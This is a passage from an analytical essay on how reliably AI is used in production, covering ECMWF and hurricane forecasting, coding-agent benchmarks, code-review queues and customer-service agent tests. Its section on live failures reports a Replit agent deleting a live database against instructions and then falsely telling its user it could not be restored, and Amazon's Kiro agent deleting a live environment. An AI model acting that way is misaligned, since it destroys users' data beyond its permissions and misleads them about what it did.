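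The accuracy of each step matters more than the number of steps. ECMWF's physical model takes 1,920 steps of 450 seconds each to produce a ten-day forecast. Its AI model, AIFS, produces one in about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor, and ECMWF estimates that it uses about one-thousandth of the energy per forecast.

### How to score a forecast

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened. Anomaly correlation measures how well the forecast's pattern of departures from normal matches the real pattern. A score of 1 means the patterns match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

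Suppose four towns turn out to be 4 and 2 degrees warmer than normal and 2 and 4 degrees colder. The table shows the departures from normal in three forecasts:

| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D | RMSE | Anomaly correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | +4 | +2 | −2 | −4 | | |
| Patchy forecast | +3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 1.6 | 0.89 |
| Timid forecast | +2 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
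| Normal weather everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | undefined |

The patchy forecast misses by 1, 2, 2 and 1 degrees. The squares of these errors add up to 10 and average 2.5, and the square root of that average is about 1.6. The departures in each row average zero, so the forecast's anomaly correlation is the sum of the products of forecast and real departures (24) divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares (√(18 × 40), or about 26.8).

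A forecast that predicts every departure from the climate average at half its actual size still has a perfect anomaly correlation. A forecast can therefore score well on this measure while consistently underestimating extremes.

According to ECMWF's user guide, a forecast is no longer useful for predicting where large weather systems will be once its anomaly correlation falls below 0.6. A single run of the physical model typically falls below that level around day eight or nine.

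### From research to routine use

ECMWF began running AIFS four times a day in October 2023 and made the forecasts public. It put the system into full operation on 25 February 2025, alongside the physical model. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF released version 2 on 12 May 2026, the same day it upgraded the physical model.

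In 2025, the errors of ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, were 5% to 15% lower than those of its physical model for most variables up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. AIFS could forecast rain up to a day further ahead than the physical model with the same accuracy. It was much better at predicting the tracks of tropical cyclones but tended to underestimate their strength. ECMWF built both models, so it has less reason than most developers to overstate the AI model's performance.

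The advantage may be smaller for people who use the forecasts, because weather services usually correct a model's known biases statistically before publishing. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two systems' wind forecasts at more than 9,000 weather stations between July and November 2025. Correction removed much of the difference. Most of the remaining significant differences were at short range, where the physical model was better.

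The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the National Weather Service, put its own AI models into operation in December 2025. One of them produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3% of the computing that the physical model needs, according to Jacobs in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*. In May 2026, India's weather service launched a model that combines AI with physical models to predict when the monsoon will reach each district subdivision. It forecasts up to four weeks ahead, with a margin of error of about four days, and farmers will use it to decide when to sow (Outlook Business, *How AI Could Make India's Monsoon Forecasts Faster and More Accurate*).

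American hurricane forecasters have gone furthest in trusting AI over physical models. The National Hurricane Center began using a model from Google DeepMind in 2025. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, found that DeepMind's model beat every other model on both track and strength over that year's Atlantic season, though not for every storm. When Hurricane Isaias formed in October 2026, the Center kept its forecast close to DeepMind's, while many physical models predicted a weaker storm on a different track (KSL, *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*). Physical models had at first predicted that the storm would head towards southeastern Louisiana. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as DeepMind's model had predicted from the start (KJZZ, *How AI is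 transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

### Fine detail and record-breaking weather

Many AI models smooth out the weather because developers train them to reduce squared error. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two ports, bringing winds of 20 metres a second there and leaving the other port calm. A model that picks one port is right half the time and wrong by 20 at both ports the other half, so its average squared error is 200. A model that forecasts a wind of 10 at both ports is always wrong by 10, so its average squared error is 100. Training therefore favours forecasting a moderate wind at both ports, even though the storm can't produce that outcome.

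By day ten, all the AI models that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues compared had too little variation at scales below about 2,000 km. They also produced only some of the quantities that weather services need. Some services now steer a physical model towards an AI model's large-scale forecast and let the physical model fill in the local detail. With this method, the Canadian and British services roughly matched ECMWF's physical model, which normally beats theirs.

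Some of the other faults were easier to fix. An early version of AIFS often forecast negative amounts of rain. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step to the model that changes negative amounts to zero, and training with this step also improved the rain forecasts.

Underestimating extremes is a more serious fault, since people need forecasts most in extreme weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on heat, cold and wind in 2018 and 2020 that broke local records going back to 1979. ECMWF's physical model was more accurate than all of them at almost every lead time. The further the weather went beyond the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

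Zhang also worked on Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which found that the ranking depends heavily on the choice of score. A test that looks only at records that occurred doesn't penalise false alarms, and the physical model gives many of them. For every 100 heat records at points on land in 2022, their rates imply the following:

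| Model | Records forecast correctly | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physical model | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

Compared with Aurora, the physical model misses 26 fewer records but gives 88 more false alarms, so it is the better choice when a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is probably true for a city deciding whether to open cooling centres, but may not be for a power company deciding whether to buy expensive extra supply.

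These models each give a single forecast, but an ensemble gives a probability, which lets the city act on a 10% chance of record heat while the power company waits for 50%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with ECMWF's physical ensemble over 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physical ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. Statistical correction lowered the physical ensemble's share to between 9% and 16%, but its probabilities were still less accurate than those of the AI ensembles.

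This is good evidence that AI's weakness on record heat came largely from asking models for a single best guess. But Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature in one year, and they leave open whether AI can forecast cyclones or rainfall more extreme than any on record.

### Why production came quickly

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days by comparing it with the weather that followed. Before ECMWF declared its AI forecasting system, AIFS, operational, it had run the system in public for about 16 months, producing roughly 2,000 forecasts of the whole planet. Developers can also test a model on past years left out of its training data. Trial forecasts harm nobody, so weather forecasting is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's example of chess than to driving.

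ECMWF publishes its models' scores and, in *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, advises users to learn a model's habitual errors and interpret its forecasts accordingly. Farmers and shipping companies were allowing for forecast errors in their plans long before AI, so they could benefit from an AI model that was often wrong, as long as it was wrong less often than the physical model. Hospitals that bought the sepsis alert had no similar public record of its performance.

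Weather services also had to reorganise very little. The National Hurricane Center's forecasters already blended several models for each storm, so they could add an AI model and give it more weight as its record improved. They still decide what to tell the public. The Center's Dan Brown says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told KJZZ that he was uncomfortable not knowing why the AI gets the right answer, but the Center used it because forecasters could see how often it was right.

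Checks of forecasts are less conclusive for extreme weather. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard datasets of the weather in 2022, both from ECMWF, and found that only about half of the heat records in one were also in the other. When they switched datasets, the AI ensembles lost much of their lead. The AI ensembles were ahead again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations.

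### What would happen if someone switched it off

If ECMWF turned off AIFS, its physical model would still produce the next forecast. Rain forecasts would lose up to a day of useful warning, and cyclone tracks would be less certain. Some people would be worse off, as residents of the Florida Panhandle might have been if forecasters had focused on Louisiana in the first days of Isaias. But weather forecasting would not stop or badly degrade, so AI is not central to society in this field.

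Turning off the physical model would do far more damage, because AIFS would have no analysis to start from. The two are so closely tied that when Clare, Hahner and colleagues started the old AIFS from the upgraded physical model's analysis, its errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20%, and ECMWF had to train the new version on data from the upgrade (*Implementation of AIFS v2*). Google DeepMind's latest model, WeatherNext 3, takes in satellite images directly and makes a new forecast every hour, but it still needs ECMWF's analysis (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*).

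Physical models also still add information of their own. NOAA runs an ensemble that is half AI and half physical. In early tests, it consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensembles, according to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025).

AI forecasting may eventually work without physical models. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype, now running in real time, that was trained only on observations and makes its forecasts from the latest 30 hours of them. So far it uses only a limited part of the available data. If it became as good as AIFS, weather services would have a strong financial reason to spend less on physical models.

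ECMWF says in its *Newsletter no 187* (2026) that its aim is "not to replace physically based modelling", and NOAA has said much the same. But the National Weather Service is moving its supercomputing to the cloud, partly so it can shift capacity from physical models to AI if AI improves quickly, according to FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction*.

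Poorer countries could come to depend on AI sooner. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues note that fast AI models could help more countries produce their own forecasts. A country that could never afford a supercomputer has no physical model of its own to fall back on. For now, though, it would still need someone else's analysis of current weather conditions to start the AI model.

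## Software development

Computer code is even easier to check than a weather forecast, because a programmer can run it minutes after writing it. Coding agents, which read a project's files, edit them and run the result, still fail very often at realistic work. Even so, 95% of the more than 700 software companies in a Harvard study had introduced them by March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

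### How often the agents fail

A coding agent's failure rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Many benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, give an AI a real problem from an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and change, and run automatic tests on its solution. FrontierCode, from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has a stricter standard. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it tests whether the maintainer, the person in charge of a project, would merge the change, meaning accept it into the official code.

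The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gives scores on both tests for three models:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 5.7% |

The tasks and the grading both differ, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much working code a maintainer would reject. But someone who saw only the first column would badly overestimate how much of the models' work could go straight into a product.

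In October 2026 Cognition released a harder version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task building tests from projects they maintain. The instructions are informal and leave much unsaid, as a colleague's would. Without being told, an agent should reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that catch real bugs. If the request mentions a bug in one part of the program that also exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes it in both.

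Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 49.1%. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, according to NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. The best open-weight models in Cognition's comparison scored below 20%.

Fable 5.2's 49.1% is an average score, which differs from the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. A solution that breaks any essential requirement gets zero, and the others earn marks on a weighted checklist. If the solutions that met every essential requirement averaged 85%, about 58% of all solutions met them. Human programmers might not score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, and checking often exposed subtle faults in the accepted version. So Fable 5.2 probably fails somewhat less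 than half the time, by a standard that some merged human code would not meet.

OpenAI has measured its agents on its own staff's work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, it estimated how often agents completed a task without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds three of the figures by kind of work:

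| Research work at OpenAI | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, March 2026 | 23% |
| Tasks of 2–4 hours, October 2026 | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, March 2026 | 13% |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours, October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

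The hours are how long the tasks take a person, as in METR's measurements, but the success rates are much lower than METR's time horizons would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* criticizes this gap.

The improvement since March is large, but OpenAI warns that some of it may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). People who have learned what an agent does well will stop giving it other tasks, so its success rate will rise even if the model stays the same.

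### Why an agent that fails half the time is worth using

Long before AI, programmers had built an unusually good system for catching mistakes. Version control software keeps every earlier version of a program, so anyone can undo a bad change. Automatic tests run on each proposed change, and a colleague usually reads it before it is merged. Many companies then release the new version to a small share of users first. Most errors never reach the public, and a company can often reverse the rest within minutes.

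The invoice example can show how much the ability to undo matters. Keep its figures, with a check that costs 10 and catches 95% of errors, but suppose that an uncaught error costs 100 instead of 1,000 because someone can reverse it. The success rates below are three of OpenAI's, and the costs are still invented:

| Agent's success rate | Value if an uncaught error costs 1,000 | Value if it costs 100 | Value of a person |
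|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (code that serves models) | 19.3 | 53.0 | 60 |
| 46% (tasks of 2–4 hours) | 38.8 | 63.1 | 60 |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 69.5 | 78.9 | 60 |

When people can undo errors, the agent needs to succeed only about 40% of the time to beat the person, down from 69%. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can then be worth using, but only barely. If the cost of checking its work rose from 10 to more than about 13, the company would do better to give the task to a person.

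OpenAI's researchers act as if agents are worth much more than that. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. Infobae reports that each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer plus a 2024 model. Some of the same researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce slop that needs close review.

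OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The questions were hypothetical, and the respondents build the product and don't pay for it, but their answers measure dependence better than a count of users does. If every coding agent stopped tonight, existing software would keep running, so hospitals and banks would not notice at first. Over time, security fixes and new features would take longer to arrive, especially at companies that had stopped hiring programmers.

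### How much faster the laboratories are going

AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of code changes entirely by themselves in September 2026, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed human work, and a person checks every change before release. These figures come from the company's October safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, as the Russian technology site iXBT describes it in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The share of code AI writes is much higher than the share of changes it completes alone because an agent can write nearly all of a change and still need a person to explain the goal, reject a bad design or fix the last ten lines.

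DeepMind concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research overall, based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists and an index of Gemini's scores on 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards, about 30% faster, but DeepMind could not distinguish the change from chance. Argon scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more computing power and investment.

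Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. He told the Financial Times, in an interview published on 29 November, that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He also said that people would keep overseeing the process, Mathur reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026).

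He may have been describing newer models than the October report covered, or using "a major factor" loosely to mean that engineers rely on AI every day, which the report also found. But his claim is hard to reconcile with the report's explanation of why Argon did so well, and a chief executive competing for customers has reason to prefer the more exciting account. The index is better evidence until DeepMind publishes a newer one.

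Anthropic may be seeing a larger effect. METR investigated the company from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted some of the findings, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't fully judge the estimate. DeepMind's 30% is at the bottom of METR's range, and the two companies may really differ.

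Writing code is also only part of research. OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), warns that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of coding, and that people still decide which ideas to pursue. Researchers who worked on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

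### Whether developers save time

Programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers expected AI to save them time and afterwards believed it had, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) summarises the trial and its sequel.

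The 19% slowdown is out of date, since it was measured with tools from early 2025. It also applied to developers who already knew their code well, and so had the least to gain from help finding their way around it. The lasting lesson is that developers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Surveys that ask programmers to estimate their own time savings are still common, and they could be wrong even about whether AI speeds up the work or slows it down.

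METR's follow-up with newer agents suggested a speed-up, but METR concluded that it could not give a firm figure. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for half of their tasks, so some declined to take part and others held back the tasks they least wanted to do by hand. For example, if a developer's tasks all take equally long by hand, and AI halves the time for half of them and doesn't affect the rest, it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving would be only about 17%.

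Measurements of task time had also become unreliable, because a developer who starts three agents, answers email and then reviews the results can't easily say how long each task took.

Both problems arose because developers had come to depend on the tool, so this kind of trial gets harder to run as AI gets more useful. Salman and colleagues also raise the possibility that programmers take on more of the work that AI has made quick, such as building small tools for their own use. Even a perfect measurement of time per task could then overstate the benefit, because a huge speed-up on low-value work adds little.

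Records from whole companies avoid some of these difficulties. The economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton analysed 300 million events, such as code changes and completed tasks, from companies employing more than 700,000 people. Their data run from 2021 to March 2026. UA.News reports these changes after companies introduced coding agents:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Requests to merge a change | +23% |
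| Planned tasks and features completed | No significant change |
| Time from request to merge | +49% |
| Review comments per request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

The share of requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, which suggests more defects, though reviewers caught these ones. Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of the planned tasks, so companies were not simply attempting bigger projects.

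This is fairly strong evidence that extra code had not yet led to more products at the typical company. However, the data may be too noisy to show a modest gain, and they predate the models that OpenAI measured in October. Companies that had just adopted agents may also have needed time to adapt, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

### When review becomes the bottleneck

If agents write code faster but people still read it at the old speed, the work piles up in front of the readers. The delay grows faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, in which requests arrive at random, the average time from request to finished review is

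Time = s ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the time one review takes and u is the share of their time that reviewers are busy. If reviewers are busy 60% of the time, a request takes 2.5 times as long as the review itself. With 23% more requests they are busy 74% of the time, and the average request takes 53% longer than before, close to the 49% that Chen and Stratton found. Another 23% would make the wait more than four times the original. After a third increase of the same size the reviewers could never catch up.

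The match with 49% is partly luck, because I chose the starting figure of 60%, and real companies also changed how many people did reviews and how carefully they did them. But the model explains how a company could adopt agents without trouble at first and then get stuck, even though growth continued at a similar rate.

Companies have responded by assigning more reviewers and having AI do some of the review. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used AI for some review, and AI wrote 23% of the comments. This has not been enough to relieve reviewers. Requests rose by 23% and comments per request by 35%, so total comments rose by about 66%. Even if AI wrote none of the comments before, people were writing about 27% more than they used to, or 12% more per reviewer.

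Letting AI do all the reviewing would remove the queue, but an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Rushed human reviewers are not much safer. If they caught only half the errors in the invoice example, an agent with a 46% success rate would be worth about 24 instead of 63, even if errors were easy to undo.

### Failures that reached live systems

The worst failures tend to happen where nobody can review or undo the agent's action in time. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. The agent also told him that he could not restore the database, which was wrong, and he later restored it.

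Reviewers would have had a chance to catch bad code, but the deletion took effect at once. Version control doesn't normally cover the data in a live database, so Lemkin depended on a backup. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make restoring a backup easier and add a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Only the planning mode relies on the agent. Separating the databases protects live data however badly the agent behaves, because the agent can't reach it.

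Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use Lemkin's case to argue that the average success rate hides what matters most. An agent that sorts a list wrongly and an agent that deletes a database have each failed one task. They therefore score an agent's safety separately, as

Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of the violations)

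where severity runs from 0.25 for low to 1 for high. They keep this score out of their overall measure of reliability, since good behaviour on most tasks would otherwise hide a rare catastrophe. Across 15 models, they found that two years of releases had brought only small improvements in reliability, even as accuracy rose.

Amazon's cloud business had a comparable failure in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a live system, and that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Customers in part of China lost a tool for tracking their cloud spending for 13 hours. Amazon called this user error, saying that the engineer had broader permissions than intended and that a person could have made the same mistake. It then required a second person to review access to live systems.

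Amazon's explanation is plausible, but it is a weak defence of agents, since a cautious engineer with the same permissions would probably not have deleted the environment. Both companies kept using agents but reduced how much an agent could destroy before anyone noticed.

### Proofs instead of review

Tests check a program on the inputs somebody thought to try, while formal verification proves mathematically that the program has a stated property on every input the proof covers. A small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof or trust whoever wrote it. People only have to read and agree with the statement of what was proved, which can be far shorter than the code.

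Formal verification used to take too much work for almost all software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic describes the project in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*.

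AI is also getting faster at writing proofs. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the newer model produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. NewsBricks reports that an earlier attempt by an unreleased Claude model took 11 days.

Formal verification helps where code review is hardest, because a proof checker can handle a thousand changes as easily as one, and an unreliable agent can keep trying until the checker accepts its proof.

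But a proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program and requires only that its output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Writing down everything a payroll system should do, including the exceptions only one clerk remembers, could be harder than writing the system.

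Anthropic's proofs are much narrower than that. One shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error, a common source of security holes, on any input up to a set size. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't show that their answers are right. So a reviewer still has to judge whether the code does its job, and FrontierCode's maintainers would still have to decide whether they wanted it.

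Proofs that a program is correct also rest on assumptions about things outside the program. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that run across several computers and whose developers had proved them correct. It found 16 bugs, caused by false assumptions about such things as the operating system, the network and the verification tools.

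## AI agents in customer service and company operations

Customer service has no proof checker and few automatic tests. If an AI agent wrongly tells a customer that her refund is on its way, she reads the answer before anyone at the company can correct it. Stories about companies regretting their use of AI often concern customer service, so if high failure rates are keeping AI out of production anywhere, they should be keeping it out of customer service.

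### How often the agents fail

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) has become the standard test of customer-service agents. Sierra, a company that sells such agents, developed it.

The test simulates a shop and an airline. The agent gets a written policy and a set of tools for reading and changing the company's records. A second language model plays the customer and follows private instructions. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle, exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and know how much money she would save. The conversation can vary, but only one final state of the records is correct. A program checks that the records match that state and that the agent gave the customer the facts she needed. An agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm it.

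Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on every one of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If an agent succeeds in three runs out of four, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so pass^2 is 0.5. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which would be 1 here for k = 2. That suits code, because a programmer can discard attempts that fail the tests. A customer gets only one attempt, and the next customer with the same problem expects the same answer.

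GPT-4o completed 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks on the first attempt. By spring 2026, leading models routinely completed more than 80% of these older tasks on the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, set in an online bank. The agent has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents, and some of the tools it needs are mentioned only there. The average task draws on about 19 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's recent transactions require the agent to cancel it instead. Giving agents the right documents at the start raised the best score only from about 25% to 40%, so most of the difficulty lay in applying the rules.

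The latest banking score below comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a page that an independent testing company keeps up to date:

| Tasks | Model | One attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (of eight) |
| Airline, June 2024 | GPT-4o | 35% | — |
| Banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (of four) |
| Banking, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (of four) |
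| Banking, December 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | — |

The best banking score doubled in nine months, although Artificial Analysis ran its own tests and may have set up the agents differently. GPT-5.5 succeeded four times in a row on 20.6% of tasks, compared with the 2% expected if its attempts had been independent. Its failures therefore fell largely on the same tasks each time, as in METR's tests. A bank could in principle identify those requests and send them to people.

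AI agents do worse on phone calls than in text. In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, voice agents completed 26% to 38% of the older tasks when the simulated caller had an accent, a noisy background and a bad line, compared with about 85% for the best text agents. If the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address, it could not identify the caller, and every later step failed. But according to Sierra, the best voice score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026.

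Agents that maintain a company's computer systems also fail often. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests whether they can find the cause of a breakdown by reading logs and tracing dependencies between components. The leading models scored below 50% in May.

These tests use deliberately difficult tasks. Real companies also get many simple questions, such as where a parcel is, so their customers would see a much lower failure rate than 49%. How much lower depends on the mix of easy and hard requests, which companies rarely publish.

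### Whether reliability has kept up with capability

Rabanser and colleagues judge agents on four dimensions of reliability as well as success rate. The dimensions come from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks that require browsing the web and handling files.

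| Dimension | What it measures | What changed in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task | Little |
| Robustness | Whether it copes when a tool fails, a data format changes or the customer rephrases the request | Most models already coped with faulty tools, and rephrasing still caused trouble |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and separates its successes from its failures | The match improved, but on GAIA the separation did not |
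| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how badly | Fewer violations, most often wrong charges or refunds |

The small overall gain in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues found came mostly from τ-bench, with almost none on GAIA. Of their findings, the one about rephrasing matters most for customer service. An agent that can handle a broken database connection may still respond differently to "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

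Rabanser and colleagues deliberately measured consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that fails every time scores a perfect 1. On the corrected airline tasks, Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent that was right 32% of the time with a consistency of 0.69, and one that was right 78.5% of the time with a consistency of 0.50, though few companies would choose the first. A reliability score can therefore stay flat while customers get much better results. On pass^4, which rewards only repeated success, the best banking agent's score more than doubled between March and May, while its first-attempt score rose by about half.

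The evidence is also limited. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They tested each model with only one set of surrounding software on each benchmark, and different software might have changed the results.

Some researchers argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an employee's assistant but unacceptable when working unsupervised.

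### How companies use agents that fail

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams about how they deployed the AI agents they build (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2026). The main results come from 86 respondents whose agents were in production or in a pilot.

Reliability was the main obstacle. When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The agents were in use anyway because their builders had limited what they could do. Of the 60 people who answered a question about this, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% said fewer than five. Errors have less chance to add up in a short run, and a person is more likely to notice them.

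In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that helps clinics obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in an isolated test environment. Another team's agent investigates faults in live computer systems that it can read but not change, so the worst it can do is give an engineer a misleading report. Some teams use a second model to rate the agent's answers, after which experts review the doubtful ones and people check a random sample of the rest.

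About half of the agents served their own company's staff, who can spot an odd answer more easily than a customer can. Two thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for a response, which leaves more time to check answers than a live chat does.

The invoice example shows why live chat needs tighter limits. Suppose an agent gets 80% of requests right and nobody checks its answers. With the example's original figures, the agent is worth more than a person only if an uncaught error costs less than 95, which is slightly less than the value of a right answer. A wrong answer about opening hours probably costs less than 95, and a refund to the wrong account probably costs more. A company therefore doesn't have to wait for a better model. It can let the agent answer questions but not handle refunds.

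Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached at least a pilot, so they can't show how many never did. They recruited largely through their own networks and events connected with the University of California, Berkeley, and their funders include Amazon, Google, IBM and other companies that sell AI. The step counts are a year old, and newer agents can probably run for longer.

Companies were still setting similar limits in 2026. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, gives several examples but warns that most published results come from the companies themselves or their suppliers. At Duke Energy, an American power company, agents coordinate grid-planning simulations and engineers make the decisions. DBS, a bank in Singapore, uses chains of 70 to 80 agents to help write credit memos, but its staff are responsible for the final analysis. The ride-hailing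 company Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to people. It doesn't script every step of the other cases, because rigidly scripted agents can't handle unforeseen situations.

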